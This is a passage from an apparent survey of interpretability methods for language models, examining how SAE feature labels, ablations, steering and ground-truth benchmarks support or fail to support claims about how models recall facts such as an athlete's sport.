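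The choice of active examples also affects how well a label scores. *Sparse Transformer* favours strong activations, which are easier to describe. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on random text fragments alone than on a mixture of top-activating and random fragments, although SAE features still did better than the baselines. Part of the drop may occur because sparse features are rarely active on random fragments, but a label that fits a feature's strongest activations may also fit the rest less well.

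No version of this procedure changes anything inside the model, so even a perfect score would show only that the label predicts when the feature is active.

### Four claims behind one label

Suppose, as an invented example, that the 20 texts that activate a feature most strongly all mention Paris, so a language model labels it "Paris". A researcher could mean any of four things by this label:

- The feature fires on Paris, which means that it is active on texts that mention Paris and rarely on others.
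- It represents Paris, so its activation carries the information that the text is about the French capital and not just that it contains the word.
- The model uses it for Paris, so changing the feature changes what the model says about the city.
- It is the only part that the model uses for Paris.

Researchers can easily start with evidence for the first claim and end up asserting the last. Tests on known facts can distinguish these claims if the model recalls those facts.

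| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It fires on Paris | Ask for facts about Paris in many wordings, then for the same facts about Lyon and Berlin | It is inactive on many Paris prompts or active on the others |
| It represents Paris | Ask about Paris Hilton and Paris, Texas, then about "the capital of France" without naming it | It is active for the namesakes or inactive for the description |
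| The model uses it for Paris | Remove it and ask for the country, language and continent of Paris and of Berlin | The answers about Paris don't change, or those about Berlin change just as much |
| It is the only part used for Paris | Remove it, then remove other candidate parts instead | The model still recalls some facts about Paris, or removing another part also disrupts them |

If the feature only detects the word "Paris", it could pass the test for firing and fail the test for representing. It might still be useful to the model, because recognising the word is a step towards recalling facts about the city. A feature may also be inactive for "the capital of France" because it is in an early layer, where the model hasn't yet linked the phrase to Paris.

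The claim that the model uses a feature is also too vague until the researcher names the facts that should change when the feature is removed. If removing a "Paris" feature changes the model's answer about the country but not the language, "Paris" is too broad a label. The subcomponents that Christensen and Smith linked to Kobe Bryant have the same problem, because the published tests can't show whether they represent his sport or his identity.

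### The same neuron on different texts

Even the claim about when a feature fires can be wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues examined individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 strongly suggested that it encodes song titles, or perhaps their typical sentence structure. On other datasets, neurons that had seemed to encode one concept seemed to encode another, and *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts from different datasets as entirely unrelated.

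The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) lists the three causes that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed. First, each dataset has its own quirks. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along a direction may resemble each other even if the direction has no single meaning. Third, the people who look for patterns make mistakes. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish directions that track a concept in all texts from those that track it only within one dataset.

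Tests on known facts usually use short, encyclopaedic sentences as prompts, so a label based on them may not hold for other kinds of text. Suppose a researcher finds a "Paris" feature using only questions about where cities are. The feature may respond to Paris in those questions but to something unrelated in novels or news reports. This problem may be less common with SAE features than with neurons, because SAE features are supposed to have clearer meanings. A researcher can check for it by repeating the labelling with texts from another source.

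### Good labels for a model that knows nothing

A transformer with random weights can't recall that Paris is in France. If labels for its features score as well as labels for a trained model's features, the score can't be evidence that a feature helps the model recall facts.

Heap and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a family of open language models, using versions with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE, but here the SAE learned normally and the model was random. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each model:

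- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with new random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained vectors for converting between tokens and activations
- a control in which the trained model receives a new random vector each time a token appears, so that "Paris" never has the same starting vector twice

They trained SAEs on each version, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled and scored 100 random features from each SAE. In the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. In smaller models, such as the 70-million-parameter one, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. The scores can sometimes distinguish a trained model from a randomised one, but they did so less well for the larger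 models.

One likely reason is that a random model still gives "Paris" the same starting vector every time. If its random layers preserve enough of that vector, an SAE can learn a feature that is active on the word, and the label "Paris" will predict the feature's activations well. The control removes this regularity, which would explain its poor scores. Heap and colleagues consider a similar explanation, that random networks preserve the sparse structure of language, and another, that they amplify or create such structure, but they leave the question open.

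Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the label scores did not reflect. Features from the randomised models tended to be active on only one or a few tokens, whereas features from the trained model were active on more tokens in later layers. This suggests that training produces more abstract features, so the result doesn't show that all SAE features in trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues also point out that an SAE may correctly describe a random network, since even a random network does something simple to its input.

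Testing a feature against a known fact distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which the label score doesn't do. A "Paris" feature in a random model could fire on text about Paris and so pass the label test, but removing it can't make the model lose the fact that Paris is in France, because the model never learned it.

### Features in the right direction that are never active

Some researchers identify SAE features by geometry instead of by reading texts. They start with a direction that they believe represents a concept and look for the feature whose output direction is closest to it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested this approach on a toy model whose true features are known.

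The toy model is trained to compress a list of 32 numbers, most of them zero, into eight and then rebuild the list. Each of the 32 numbers is a true feature. The model learned to represent 22 of them and dropped the rest. Bal trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one on the compressed activations, each with 128 features. He counted a true feature as recovered if the closest SAE direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 to it. He then activated each true feature alone, set the matching SAE feature to zero, and measured how the toy model's output changed.

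According to the paper's abstract, up to 77% of recovered features in the poor SAE, and 9% in the good one, were causally inert, meaning that the SAE feature was never active when the true feature was present. But the 77% is 17 of the 22 closest SAE features, whether or not they were recovered. The recovery rate for this SAE was only 11%, and Bal names just one of the 17 as having passed the 0.90 threshold. When he repeated the experiment with stricter control over the computation, the poor SAE did much better.

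| SAE | True features or concepts recovered | Inert features |
|---|---|---|
| Good, both runs | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 recovered |
| Poor, first run | 11% | 17 of all 22 closest matches |
| Poor, second run | 18 of 22 | 3 of 18 recovered |
| Published SAE for GPT-2 small | 7 of 83 | 1 of 7 recovered |

The inert features in the good SAE are surprising because they match the true directions almost perfectly, with similarities above 0.999. This happens because the toy model stored some true features in pairs, along the same line but in opposite directions, and the SAE learned one feature for each line. An SAE feature can't have a negative activation, so it is active for one member of the pair and inactive for the other. Bal's similarity measure ignores the sign, so the SAE feature counts as a match for both.

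In the second run, opposite pairs accounted for all the inert features in both SAEs, so checking the sign would have caught every one without an intervention. This makes the result less alarming. One more inert feature appeared only when Bal ran the same code on a different operating system.

When Bal forced one of the SAE features in these pairs to a negative value, the output for the supposedly inert true feature rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. Ablation had no effect because the SAE feature was already at zero. Someone monitoring the SAE feature would therefore never see this true feature, but could still use the SAE feature to steer the toy model. So a part can control X without firing on X, and the four claims can't be ordered so that each requires the one before it.

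Nobody knows the true features of GPT-2 small. For each of 83 concepts, Bal wrote eight prompts that express it and eight that don't, and used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the concept's direction. Even with the threshold for a match lowered to 0.50, only seven concepts had one, which is too few to estimate how common inert features are. More worryingly, one SAE feature was the closest to eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. A researcher who named features by their closest concept, without a threshold, could have given this one any of eight names.

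### Does removing a word's feature matter?

Features that are active on a single word should be the easiest to label correctly. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed such features one at a time from several models, including versions of Gemma and Llama. They measured how much each removal lowered the logit for the feature's word, and compared this with the effect of removing other features that were about as active.

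The reported effect is significant in 178 of 208 layer conditions (86%). In those conditions, the single-word features as a group did more damage than the controls, which doesn't mean that 86% of the features matter. The results for individual features are much weaker, especially for names, and known facts are mostly about names.

| Type of word | Features | Average change in logit | Share with a change above 0.1 |
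|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 176 | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | 1,225 | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 2,222 | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 13,827 | −0.063 | 13% |

A fall of 0.07 in a word's logit would reduce its probability from 50% to a little over 48% if the other logits stayed the same. Most proper-noun features therefore have little effect by this measure.

But this measure doesn't test whether the model can still recall facts about the word. Cho and colleagues recorded the word's logit at the positions where its feature is active, which are mostly the positions of the word itself. For a "Paris" feature, this shows whether the model becomes less likely to write "Paris" directly after "Paris". The feature could be essential for recalling that Paris is in France and still have almost no effect on that logit.

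Geometry could also produce some effect. Cho and colleagues selected features whose output directions resemble a word's embedding, the vector the model initially uses to represent that word. Removing such a direction may lower the word's logit whatever role the feature plays. To check this, they tested control features that were equally close to an embedding. The single-word features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine cases tested, so geometry alone doesn't explain the result.

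A feature's importance depends on which SAE produced it. In a comparison of 627 pairs of features for the same words, taken from two types of SAE on Gemma models, one type's features had larger effects. A statement such as "the model uses its Paris feature" is therefore incomplete without the name of the SAE.

### When nothing changes

As with any ablation, a null result for the "Paris" feature may only mean that other parts of the model can supply the same answers. Cho and colleagues found evidence of such redundancy. They removed single-word features from two Llama-based models and measured how highly the activation at the same layer ranked the word among all possible tokens. For 96% to 98% of the features, the word's average rank after removal was no worse than about twice its original rank. For most of the Gemma SAEs, this was true of 62% to 71% of the features.

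The paper describes this as recovery, but the measurement came from the same layer, so later layers had no opportunity to compensate. The rest of the activation must already have carried enough information about the word. The SAEs with the highest recovery ran only on Llama-based models, so the models themselves may explain part of the contrast with Gemma, which the abstract presents as a difference between SAEs on the same model.

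Removing related features together is a better test when information is redundant. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, did this for tasks that Gemma-2-2B has to learn from the prompt. In one task, the prompt assigns arbitrary answers to groups of words, and the model must find one of these groups in a longer list and give that group's answer. They selected features active on at least 90% of the examples the model had answered correctly. With one SAE, this gave nine features, and removing them together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features that were similarly active left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

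Hoang and colleagues chose these features only by when they were active, so activity can be a good guide to which features matter. It was a weaker guide with another SAE and a copying task, where removing the selected features left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls. Hoang and colleagues also point out that removing features as a group doesn't show that each one is necessary.

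### A label that passes causal tests

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found SAE features that seem to distinguish entities Gemma 2 knows from those it doesn't. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They searched for features active on one group but not the other across all four types. The best feature for unknown entities is active on the invented player Wilson Brown and the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

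One test measured how often the features were active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown entities were active more often on these titles, as expected from their label, and the features for known entities were active less often.

Ferrando and colleagues then ran causal tests. The chat version of Gemma 2 sometimes refuses to answer questions about unknown entities. On 100 such questions, strengthening the unknown-entity feature in the 2-billion-parameter model raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for every type of entity. The same intervention made the model refuse to say where LeBron James was born, although it normally answers "Akron, Ohio". For comparison, they also strengthened ten random features by the same amount.

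The interventions were about twice as large as the activation itself, so they show what the feature can do more than what it normally does. The next experiment is better evidence of normal use. It altered every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the feature's direction. Refusals became much less common, so the model must rely on this direction, at least in part, when it refuses.

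They also traced how the feature might affect recall. Like Geva and colleagues, they found attention heads in later layers that move an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the entity, even when the model could normally recall its attributes.

These results support the claim that the model uses the feature, but they don't show that it is the only part involved. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The label might also need refining, because entities that a model doesn't know are usually obscure, and the feature could be responding to obscurity rather than missing knowledge. Researchers could check this by testing obscure entities whose attributes the model does recall. They would also need a stricter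 filter for recall, because the model may have guessed some of the attributes, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge.

### Labels based on what a feature does

Labels usually describe the texts that activate a feature, so they can be poor guides to steering. Bhalla and colleagues cite a feature labelled "references to coffee" that sometimes encodes beans and coffee beans instead. Strengthening it only sometimes makes the model mention coffee. They think such labelling errors explain much of the poor performance of SAEs in their steering tests.

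Researchers can instead label a feature by the words that become more likely when it is stronger, and Bhalla and colleagues' results suggest that this would help. Two of their methods, called lenses, describe activations in terms of the words the model is about to produce, so a "coffee" direction is by definition tied to the output "coffee". With the lenses, the model mentioned the chosen topic about 50% and 60% of the time while its text stayed close to normal coherence, which was better than with SAEs. However, the lenses differ from SAEs in more than their labels, so this isn't a direct test of output-based labels. Arad and colleagues, cited by Hoang and colleagues, found that some SAE features mainly capture patterns in the input while others have an understandable effect on the output, and that how well steering works depends on the type of feature.

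It can be useful to label the same feature both by the texts that activate it and by the words it makes more likely. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma chat model that tends to be more active before wrong answers than before correct ones. The texts that activate it most are about unknown causes and undisclosed details, and the words it makes more likely are also about things being unknown. This agreement makes the label more credible than either source would alone.

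A label based on a feature's effect on the output can still fail when the prompt changes. Hoang and colleagues tested features that SAEBench's mask had selected for separating a city's country from its other attributes. They removed each feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in logits across the whole vocabulary. Among the features with enough data, only 5 of 7,715 in one SAE, 14 of 1,167 in another and 6 of 1,750 in a third pushed the logits in a consistent direction.

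This result suggests that researchers can't assume that a feature's effect on one prompt will be the same on others. It doesn't refute the labels, because a feature that represents Paris should support "France" when the prompt asks for the country and "French" when it asks for the language. The mask also selected thousands of features, many of which may hardly matter.

### From a label to a causal claim

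A label is cheap to produce and gives researchers something specific to test. For the "Paris" feature, they could proceed as follows:

1. Turn the label into a prediction. List the known facts that should change when the feature is removed and those that should stay the same.
2. Check when the feature is active, using texts from a second source, weak activations and namesakes such as Paris Hilton. Count how often it is inactive on prompts about Paris. This takes no intervention, and Bal notes that it would have exposed all of the opposite pairs.
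3. Label features from a copy of the model with random weights. If those labels score just as well, ignore the score when judging whether the feature reflects anything the model has learned.
4. Remove the feature while the model answers questions about facts that it recalls, and run the usual controls. Then replace the feature's value with the one from a prompt about another city.
5. If the answers don't change, remove features with similar labels or directions at the same time before concluding that the model doesn't use this one.
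6. Test steering separately if that is the goal, on several kinds of prompts.
7. Claim only what the tests support, name the SAE, and repeat the tests after retraining the SAE or changing the model.

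## How far does a known answer fix the mechanism behind it?

Suppose a feature passes all of these tests, and removing it stops the model from answering "golf" for Tiger Woods but changes little else. The model then depends on the feature for this answer, but we still don't know how the model gets from the name to the sport, because several mechanisms would produce the same word. A single MLP might store the pair and write "golf" directly. Early layers might collect many of the model's stored facts about Woods, and a later layer might select the sport from them. Or several parts of the model might each make "golf" slightly more likely.

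Many different mechanisms can produce the same answer because the residual stream is a running sum. Apart from a rescaling step, GPT-2 XL's logit for "golf" is a sum of 97 numbers, one from the last token's initial vector and one from each of the model's 48 attention layers and 48 MLPs. The correct answer shows only that this sum is higher than the sum for any other word. Interventions rule out some combinations of these numbers, but many remain.

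The mechanism behind the same kind of answer also seems to vary in practice. Choe and colleagues found signs that Qwen models rely more on early attention than GPT models do when recalling the same kind of fact. One model can use different parameters to recall the same fact when the question format changes. An edited model may also reach its new answer through a mechanism the original model never used, as in Friedman and Song's Eiffel Tower example.

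### Enrichment and extraction

Geva and colleagues divide recall into three steps: the model adds attributes to the subject's vector, passes the relation to the last token, and extracts the right attribute.

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" studied enrichment, in which a model adds information about a subject to the vector at the subject's last token. The paper converted this vector into words as if it came from the final layer. For Joe Montana, a former American football player, GPT-J's vector at layer 22 gave words including "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The paper then measured the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 XL to zero at that token reduced the share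 by about 88%, while doing the same with attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

It makes sense for the model to collect many attributes at "Woods", because the words that specify which one is needed come later in the prompt. But some of these attributes are wrong. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2 XL's words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

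Blocking attention from the last token to the words outside the subject reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers than that of blocking attention to the subject, which suggests that the relation reaches the last token first and is then used to select an attribute.

To study extraction, Geva and colleagues checked whether any single layer's contribution at the last token would rank the model's answer first by itself. At least one attention layer did so for 68.2% of the queries, and at least one MLP did so for 31.3%. When attention extracted the answer, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention doesn't simply copy the strongest attribute. Extraction became up to 50% less common when attention received an early, less enriched version of the subject's vector.

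Even in this account, the fact has no single location. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer, so part of the association may be in the heads as well as in the early MLPs. For nearly a third of the queries, no attention layer ranked the answer first. Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that converting a vector from an earlier layer into words is only approximate.

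### Several contributions that add up

A model can give the right answer even if no layer would do so alone. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found evidence of this in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They calculated how much each attention head adds directly to the logit of each word, and how much of that comes from the subject and how much from the relation. They describe four sources of the answer:

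- Subject heads attend to the subject and promote its attributes, whatever the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball".
- Relation heads attend to the relation and promote many answers of the right type. After "plays the sport of", they promote various sports, whoever the athlete is.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs at the last token also promote many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

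The table uses invented numbers to show how such contributions could combine for the prompt "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of". It leaves out the mixed heads, and the probabilities assume that these three words are the model's only possible outputs.

| Parts included | Logit for "basketball" | Logit for "Lakers" | Logit for "football" | Answer | Probability of "basketball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
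| Subject heads | 3 | 4 | 0 | Lakers | 27% |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 3 | football | 26% |
| MLPs | 2 | 0 | 3 | football | 26% |
| All three | 7 | 4 | 6 | basketball | 71% |
| All except subject heads | 4 | 0 | 6 | football | 12% |
| All except relation heads | 5 | 4 | 3 | basketball | 67% |

None of the three parts gives the right answer alone, but their sum does. "Lakers" gets support only from the subject heads and "football" only from the other two parts, while "basketball" gets support from all three.

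The choice of measure affects which parts seem to matter. The relation heads supply 2 of the 7 units for "basketball", but removing them lowers its probability by only four percentage points because they also support "football". Removing them also increases the gap between the logits for "basketball" and "football" from 1 to 2, so by that measure they seem to work against the correct answer.

Chughtai and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier work on sentences such as "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the model has to predict the other person's name. Comparing the logits of the two names can show how the model predicts one rather than the other, but not why it predicts a name at all.

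Their evidence has limits too. They used a small, handwritten dataset and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten most likely tokens. They measured only direct effects on the logits, which leaves out most of what early layers do. The boundaries between types of heads partly depend on their definitions, since they called a head "mixed" unless one source contributed over ten times as much as the other. They did test whether the relation heads depend on the subject by patching the strongest ones. This didn't reduce performance on average, which suggests that these heads don't depend on the subject, although preliminary results suggest that this is less true of larger models.

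### Why the lookup itself resisted explanation

Neither account explains how the early MLPs turn a name into a set of attributes. In 2023, interpretability researchers tried to work this out neuron by neuron in Pythia-2.8B, using the names of 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players.

The team had some success in locating the lookup. For athletes with two-token names, the first two attention layers combine the first name and surname at the surname token. MLP layers 2 to 6, counting from 0, then produce a vector from which a simple linear classifier can read the sport. The team could remove the other MLP and attention layers in this part of the model without much effect.

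They then tested two explanations of how the five MLP layers work:

1. Individual neurons might detect a full name, such as "Michael" together with "Jordan", and write the sport directly. But the neurons that write the sport already received input that depended on the combination of names, so earlier neurons must have done some of the work.

2. The first few layers might give every name an arbitrary code, and the remaining layers might look up the sport for each code. A classifier trained on the codes of some athletes should then do no better than chance on other athletes. Instead, its accuracy on new athletes rose throughout the layers that were supposed to produce the codes. This ruled out the strict version of the explanation, but the team could neither prove nor refute a looser one.

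They concluded that there may be little more to explain. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict that George Brett plays baseball, so a model largely has to memorise each pair. A lookup table doesn't need the intermediate results that a researcher could look for in an algorithm. The study also had too few facts to test complicated explanations. With about 10,000 neurons in each of the five layers, many different accounts of those neurons could fit the data on 1,500 athletes.

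After the equivalent of six to seven months of full-time work, the team gave up on explaining the lookup, though they did not rule out that someone else could. They recommended treating the early MLPs as a lookup table and studying the vectors it produces and how later layers use them. One team member later called the results fairly negative and suggested trying other approaches, such as transcoders.

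The team hadn't tried SAEs and doubted that they would solve the problem, because an SAE describes activations rather than how the weights compute them. Parameter decomposition might do better, since it works on the weights and doesn't assume that neurons are the right units. But if the model uses a table with no simpler structure, any neat series of intermediate concepts that a method produces is an artifact of the method. We can't detect this error from the known answers, because the table and the series would give the same sport for every athlete.

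### When the answer disappears but the explanation is wrong

In the Bryant example, an ablation study would probably identify the subject heads as the part that stores his sport, because removing them changes the answer to "football", while removing either of the other parts leaves "basketball" in first place. The subject heads are necessary, but they supply under half of the logit for "basketball", and without the other parts they would produce "Lakers".

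A method that reports only one of the three parts can therefore be wrong even if ablating that part removes the answer. Reporting all three would be more accurate but would score worse on any metric that rewards short explanations.

Researchers can look for missing parts in several ways:

- They can keep the reported part and remove the other candidates. If the answer changes, the report is incomplete.
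- They can remove parts in combination. Removing only the relation heads or only the MLPs leaves "basketball" in first place, but removing both makes the model answer "Lakers".
- They can add up the direct contributions of the reported parts and compare the total with the model's logit. This check covers only the final steps of recall. An early MLP that adds attributes to the subject's vector may contribute nothing directly to the logit and still be essential.

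Passing these checks makes an explanation more complete, but doesn't prove that it divides the model into the right parts. For example, if a method combined the relation heads and half of the MLPs into one part, the contributions would still add up to 7.

### Facts in known places

Researchers need more than a known answer to judge whether a proposed mechanism is correct. They can get the extra information in several ways, each with drawbacks.

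| Source of ground truth | What researchers know | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Facts injected into chosen weights | Which weights changed | Natural learning |
| Models trained on invented biographies | Which facts the model saw, and how often | Knowledge of the mechanism |
| Supervised features for one task | Features that work for this task | Assurance that the model uses the same features |
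| Toy models with a built-in mechanism | The whole computation | Realistic scale and complexity |
| Synthetic activations | Every feature and when it is active | A model that uses the features |

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, injected new information into language models at known locations. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data was collected, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they made a fresh copy of the model and randomly selected a small share of the neurons in its MLPs. They then trained only the output weights of those neurons until the model had memorised the sentence. A method for locating memorised information is scored by the share of the selected neurons it finds. Random guessing would find 1% of the selected neurons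 for every 1% of neurons reported.

Their other benchmark uses text that the model memorised during its original training, so no one knows where in the model it is stored. The benchmark removes the neurons that a method reports and measures how much of the text the model can still reproduce. Hard Concrete, which they adapted from techniques for removing unneeded parts of a network, did best of the five methods they tested. In a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, removing the 0.5% of neurons it selected made the model forget 57.7% of the target tokens on average. But with every method, removing the selected neurons also damaged the model's memory of other texts.

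Both benchmarks ranked the five methods in the same order, which would have a 1 in 120 chance of happening if the rankings were unrelated. This is encouraging for tests on known facts because it suggests that ablation can rank methods sensibly even when nobody knows the true location. The result is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing hardly predicts where edits work, since an edit can override what other parts of the model do.

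Chang and colleagues describe the selected weights as the only ones responsible for memorising the new sentence. Only those weights changed during the injection, but the model also needs many of its old weights to produce the sentence. For example, it could already continue "also known" before the injection. A method that reports an old neuron that the sentence depends on would lose no points for that neuron directly, but it would use up one of its limited guesses. Randomly scattered neurons may also be a poor model of where training would normally store a fact.

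### Invented biographies

Researchers can also train a model from scratch on biographies of invented people. They choose each person's name, sport and birthplace, and how many times and in how many wordings each fact appears, so they don't have to estimate from Wikipedia traffic which facts are rare. If they assign nationalities at random, the model can't infer a person's nationality from their name.

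But training still determines how the model stores the facts. A version of this problem arose in the athlete study, when researchers trained small networks to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of integers. They knew all the data and could generate as much as they wanted, but found these networks no easier to interpret than Pythia. Invented biographies are therefore better for checking whether a model recalls a fact than for checking an explanation of how it does so.

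### Supervised features for a known task

If researchers understand a task well, they can use labels to build the features they expect and compare an SAE with those. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for the task with two names in GPT-2 small, because earlier work had already traced its circuit. They described each sentence by the name that the model should give, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The feature for a value such as "Mary" is the average activation $a$ on sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences:

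$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{correct name} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

To change the correct name from John to Mary, researchers subtract $u_{\text{John}}$ from the activation and add $u_{\text{Mary}}$, then check whether the model gives the same answer as it does with the real activation from a sentence about Mary. These supervised features worked well, so they are a realistic standard for SAEs.

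Makelov and colleagues made the same kinds of edits with SAE features, allowing two changes per edit. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because an SAE could pass by replacing all of it. SAEs of the original design did much worse than the supervised features, but two newer designs, especially TopK SAEs, came close to matching them. An SAE with frozen random output directions did much worse, so training the directions helped.

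The favourable results come from SAEs trained on sentences from the task itself. Researchers usually train SAEs on general text, and Makelov and colleagues' SAEs with the original design did even worse when trained that way.

They acknowledge that they imposed the attributes, that their sentences follow rigid templates, and that finding suitable attributes for a new task can take a lot of work. They criticise RAVEL and similar tests for using human concepts that may not match the model's computations. They have better support for their own attributes, because they took them from a traced circuit and checked that the resulting features work. But another set of features could work equally well, and their tests deliberately allow for this. A method can therefore pass if its features are as useful as the supervised ones, even when it hasn't found the parts the model uses.

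### Mechanisms and features known by construction

Researchers can know the whole mechanism of a toy model. Bushnaq and colleagues' early tests of parameter decomposition used such models, but most toy models are much simpler than factual recall. A better test would include the additive structure that Chughtai and colleagues describe. In their example, a model must decide whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorise the answers, or add 1 if the number is divisible by 2, add another 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtract 1.5. The total is positive only when both conditions hold. Researchers could build both versions and check whether a decomposition method finds two separate contributions in the additive version and none in the memorising one.

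Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, aim for realistic scale instead. They don't build a model at all, but generate artificial activations from 16,384 known features:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero for most features) and $b$ is a constant. Each activation has 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 small, and about 34 active features on average. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a more general feature is also active, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAEs receive the activations but not the features.

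Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how well each SAE feature's activity matches that of the closest true feature. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match. The best SAEs, which used the Matryoshka design, reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain enough information to identify these features, but the SAEs didn't fully recover them. The comparison favors the classifiers, because the SAEs had no labels and only 4,096 features to represent all 16,384 true ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer features than the models do.

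Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their features one after another, reconstructed the activations best but matched the true features poorly. As the true directions overlapped more, the SAEs' reconstructions improved while their learned features got worse. This would have been hard to find without known features, because a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have preferred these SAEs.

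Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their results carry over to language models because SynthSAEBench reproduces several known patterns. For example, Matryoshka SAEs also do well on SAEBench despite their poor reconstructions. This supports using the benchmark as a first test for new designs, particularly since the overall ranking stayed the same when they varied the structure of the data. But reproducing these patterns doesn't show that real activations have the same structure as the benchmark's data. They also conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs, not the assumption that features are directions. Their results show that SAEs have problems even when this assumption is true, but the assumption could still be false for language models and cause further problems.

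SynthSAEBench also can't test whether a feature affects an answer, because no model uses its activations to produce one. One could add a small network that reads the activations and follows a known rule, such as answering "golf" only when two particular features are active. An SAE would then have to find features that both match the true ones and have the right effect on the answer.

### Does success on facts carry over to reasoning?

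Even perfect ground truth about recall wouldn't show that a method works on other behaviour. Recalling an athlete's sport is mostly lookup, while solving a problem or deciding to refuse a request may involve other kinds of steps.

There is some reason to expect results on factual recall to carry over to other tasks, because reasoning often uses recalled facts. For example, a model can combine the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A method that correctly separates Texas from the other attributes of Dallas has found something that later steps can use. Chughtai and colleagues also expect models to add up independent contributions in other tasks. The task with two names would fit this, but they don't test it.

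Chanin's audit of SAEBench provides some indirect evidence. He compared how different metrics rank the same SAEs, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between metrics was 0.44 for four SAEs that were deliberately very different, but only 0.08 for four variants of one design. If RAVEL behaves like the average metric, a large difference in scores on facts may help predict results on other tests, but a small improvement probably won't. None of these metrics tests reasoning, though, and all the SAEs come from one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

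Results can also differ between tasks. The best SAEs nearly matched supervised features on the task with two names, but fell well short of the supervised reference on RAVEL. In the name task, the model follows an algorithm in which it detects the repeated name and gives the other one. SAEs may do better when there is an algorithm to find, but the SAEs in the name task were also trained on the task's own sentences, which explains the result equally well.

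The athlete study suggests that facts may be unusually hard for some methods and unusually easy for others. A method that tries to explain the weights could fail on recall because memorised pairs have no simpler structure, yet succeed on an algorithm. A method that finds attributes in activations could do well on facts because the early layers have already collected those attributes in one place, but it might struggle with a behaviour that develops over a long answer. The researchers thought interpretability could still be useful if it explained how later layers use facts, although they accepted that their failure was a reason for some pessimism about other tasks.

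There is also evidence that SAEs perform poorly in practical use. Chanin cites studies in which simple classifiers detected concepts better than SAE features did, and prompting steered models better than SAEs did. He also cites similar negative results from Google DeepMind on a safety-related task, and concludes that existing metrics overstate how useful SAEs are. These results don't show that a good score on facts is uninformative, because they compare SAEs with other methods, not SAEs that score high on facts with SAEs that score low.

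Researchers could test directly whether the methods that do best on known facts also do best on other tasks. They could score a range of decomposition methods on the same language model, using known facts, questions that combine two facts, and a behaviour such as refusal. They would need the same budget for choosing features in each task, and SAEs trained on general text. They could compare very different methods first, and then variants of a single method.
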